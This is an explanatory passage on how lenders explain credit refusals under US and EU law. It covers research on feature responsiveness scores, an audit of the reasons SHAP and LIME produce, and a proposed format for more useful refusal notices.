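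A later change affects what applicants can do with those reasons. In April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. Under disparate impact, a practice can count as discrimination because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency had never before taken the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise such claims.

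An applicant may still learn from a notice that the lender used her postcode. But if she can show only that this excludes more black applicants than white ones, the regulation no longer supports her complaint. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it remains unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading. Neither firm lists the duty to give reasons among the changes.

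Colorado is adding a different protection. From January 1, 2027, banks will have to disclose that they used AI in a decision, show customers all the data it used to refuse them, and offer a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This would help someone like Aisha, a mortgage applicant in an example from Huang and Grote, whose bank refuses her because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She could find the mistake by reading her record, whereas a counterfactual would reveal it only if it happened to mention her debt-to-income ratio. The Colorado requirement makes a refusal easier to contest, but it does not give people advice either.

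### What European Union law requires

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

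The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

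The explanation the court suggested is close to a counterfactual. But the court tied the right to a person's ability to contest the decision, and did not limit the explanation to data that people can change. Article 15 therefore does not require actionable advice, and a company could comply by telling someone how much a different age would have mattered.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on many high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The lender does not have to tell her how to get a different decision. The act originally set August 2, 2026 as the article's start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed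 postponing the rules on high-risk systems of this kind, to December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the proposal would postpone, but it relies on that chapter's definition of high-risk systems.

The consumer credit directive, 2023/2225, which member states must apply from November 20, 2026, is more specific about loans. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her view, and a review of the decision. When a lender refuses an application, it must refer the consumer to debt advice services where appropriate. A debt adviser may well help her decide what to do, but the directive does not require the lender to disclose which changes would have led to approval.

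### Measuring whether a listed feature would work

Applicants will often read a list of reasons as advice, whatever the law intended. Cheon and colleagues tested how well such lists serve that purpose in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, which they first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025. They define the responsiveness score of feature *j* for a person with the record *x* as

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\big(f(x + a) = \text{approve} \;\big|\; a \in A_j(x)\big).$$

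The set *A*ⱼ(*x*) contains the permitted changes that start from feature *j*, along with any side effects on other features. The score is the share of those changes that would result in an approval from the model *f*.

In their example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor, and the model refuses the application. The model's responses to changes in one feature are as follows:

| Change | Loans | Guarantor | Decision |
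|---|---|---|---|
| Repay one loan | 2 | No | Approved |
| Repay two loans | 1 | No | Refused |
| Repay all three loans | 0 | No | Approved |
| Find a guarantor | 3 | Yes | Approved |

Two of the three possible changes in the number of loans work, so that feature scores 2/3. The only possible change in the guarantor feature works, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot act on it. A list based on these scores would put the guarantor first and the loans second, and leave out age.

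The score is the share of permitted changes to a feature that would lead to approval, not the applicant's chance of success. Suppose an applicant earns $50,000, needs an income of $500,000 for approval, and the analyst allows raises up to an income of $1 million. About 53% of the permitted raises would work, although hardly anyone could get one. The applicant might prefer a feature that has a lower score but is easy to change.

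Cheon and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound, because a real person may face limits that the analyst doesn't know about. This is true when the score is zero, since removing options cannot create one that works, but it is not true in general. If the last two of the applicant's three loans came from a lender who insisted that they be repaid together, the applicant could repay one loan or all three, but not two. Both remaining options work, so the score would rise from 2/3 to 1.

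### An audit of lists of reasons

Cheon and colleagues report that lenders widely use SHAP and LIME to choose the reasons they give for a refusal. The CFPB doubts that giving more than four reasons helps. The researchers therefore used each method to list up to four features for every applicant their models refused, then checked whether changing any one of those features alone would have led to approval.

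On the home-equity data with logistic regression, 41.0% of refused applicants could have been approved by changing one feature, 36.8% needed to change several together, and 22.2% had no way to be approved. In 77.3% of the SHAP explanations and 92.7% of the LIME explanations, none of the listed features would have led to approval if changed alone.

No list could have done well on this test, because 59.0% of refused people had no single feature that would work. It is fairer to look only at the other 41.0%. SHAP listed at least one feature that worked for about 55% of them, and LIME did for about 18%. The test also counts a list as a failure if it contains two features that would work only together, though such a list could help a person who guesses that she has to change both.

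An obvious remedy is to remove immutable features and list the next most important ones instead. Cheon and colleagues tried this as well. The figures below show the share of refused people who received no feature that would work alone, for logistic regression:

| Dataset | Lowest possible share | SHAP | SHAP without immutable features | LIME | LIME without immutable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
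| Home-equity credit | 59.0% | 77.3% | 70.3% | 92.7% | 76.8% |
| German credit | 25.8% | 100.0% | 65.1% | 91.7% | 59.4% |
| Financial distress | 27.6% | 46.8% | 33.1% | 65.5% | 56.0% |

Removing immutable features helped least where SHAP was already near the lowest possible share or where most features were changeable. In the German data, only 9 of 36 features can change, so immutable ones had crowded out the changeable ones. In the home-equity data, 31 of 43 can change, and removing the other 12 made less difference. Many of the remaining features could change, but changing them could not bring the given applicant up to the threshold.

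Attribution methods do not check whether changing a feature could change the prediction, and a feature can contribute a lot to a prediction without having enough room to improve. The filter also keeps a feature that people in general can change, even if this applicant has already reached its limit. It does not help people with fixed predictions, which no change available to them would alter. SHAP listed the average age of one such person's credit accounts and her use of revolving credit as reasons, and she could easily have spent years trying to improve both without changing her prediction.

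Lists based on responsiveness scores contained only features that could change the decision on their own, because the researchers left out every feature with a score of zero. A more informative result is that, on the home-equity data with logistic regression, only 41.0% of people could receive such a list, because the rest had no single feature that could change the decision. The lists contained 2.3 features on average.

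For everyone else, Cheon and colleagues suggest a warning that several features must change together or, for people who have no way to change the outcome, withholding the explanation and alerting developers or regulators. A lender in the United States would still have to give reasons to every refused applicant, and it could not leave out a principal reason just because the applicant cannot change it. Under the CFPB's interpretation, methods of choosing reasons should also give results similar to those of its two comparisons with average scores, but a responsiveness score measures something else. A lender could still use responsiveness scores to add advice to the reasons.

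The researchers trained these models themselves on public datasets. Lenders may use different models, features and ways of choosing reasons, so the percentages do not show how often real refusal notices mislead people. The results do show that an accurate list of important features can be poor advice, and that a lender must test its own model to find out how poor.

### Approved at 66% and refused at 55%

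Even a feature with a positive score can mislead someone who has to guess how to change it. Cheon and colleagues examined this with an XGBoost model that was trained on the financial-distress data and refused 23,459 people. They sampled 500 permitted changes to each feature a person could act on.

One applicant was using 99% of the available credit. The model would have approved the application if that figure had been below 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%. It would approve the applicant at 66% but refuse at 55%, although someone who has paid off more debt would normally seem a better risk. A search for the nearest counterfactual would return a value just under 67.7%. If this encouraged the applicant to pay off even more, the application could fail again.

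Another applicant had a monthly income of $4,100, and a change in income could lead to approval only if the applicant earned at least $581 less. If a notice listed "income", the applicant would almost certainly look for a raise. In 10.7% of the cases with income among the SHAP reasons, changing income could lead to approval only if income decreased.

Each decision tree in an XGBoost model splits a feature's range at certain points, so the trees' combined score can rise and fall across that range, sometimes because of a few unusual borrowers in the data. A model that adds weighted features cannot do this, because raising a feature always moves the score in the same direction. That direction can still be wrong, as with the borrower whose prediction would improve if she paid a bill 60 days late.

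Cheon and colleagues also counted the listed features for which a change would work on its own, would keep working beyond some threshold, and had to go in the direction most people would expect. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME explanations contained even one such feature, and none consisted entirely of them. Lenders can prevent many of these problems by choosing a model whose score never falls when income rises or debt shrinks, so that no applicant is told a pay cut would get her a loan.

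### What a better notice would contain

A lender could meet its legal duties and also give useful advice by keeping the two apart. The first part of the notice would list the principal reasons, including immutable ones, and show the data behind them. The second would describe changes that would have led to approval. Take the 40-year-old from the constructed example, who earns $40,000 and has been in his job for five years. His notice might read:

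- **Reasons for the refusal:** Your income was too low and your time in your current job was too short.
- **Information we used:** An income of $40,000 and five years in your current job. Tell us if either is wrong.
- **If you stay in your job:** An income of $50,000 would have been enough.
- **If your income does not change:** You would reach the required score after another two and a half years in the same job.
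- **If you change jobs:** Your years of employment would start again from zero, and you would need an income of $70,000 at first.

The words "too low" and "too short" give him more information than the law requires, because they indicate the direction of the change needed. The amounts let him judge whether a change is worth attempting. The last line states what he must not change, so he would not take a job that pays $55,000 in the belief that it would get him the loan.

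The same notice for the 65-year-old would have to list "your age lowered your score" as one of the reasons. A lender required to state this would probably remove the age penalty first.

If changing a feature helps only within certain limits, the notice should give a range that is easy to hit. The applicant who uses 99% of the available credit would be better served by advice to get below 50% than by a target range less than three percentage points wide. If someone needs to change two features together, the notice should join them with "and", because a plain list suggests that changing either one might be enough.

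Lenders may resist giving exact amounts, which reveal more of the model and can look like a promise of approval. Saying which way a value should change, and roughly by how much, would reveal less and still be far more useful than giving "length of residence" as a reason. A longer notice is also harder to read, so the lender should choose two or three options that many applicants could manage instead of listing every one it can find.

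When no permitted action could change the decision, the lender should say so plainly in the notice. For example, it might write: "We have found no change you could make to the information we use that would have led us to approve this application." The lender should write this only after a check that can rule out every permitted change. The applicant could then try another lender, ask for a review or stop spending money to raise a credit score when a higher score would not help her here. The lender would also have to count how often it sends that sentence, and a regulator could ask for the number.
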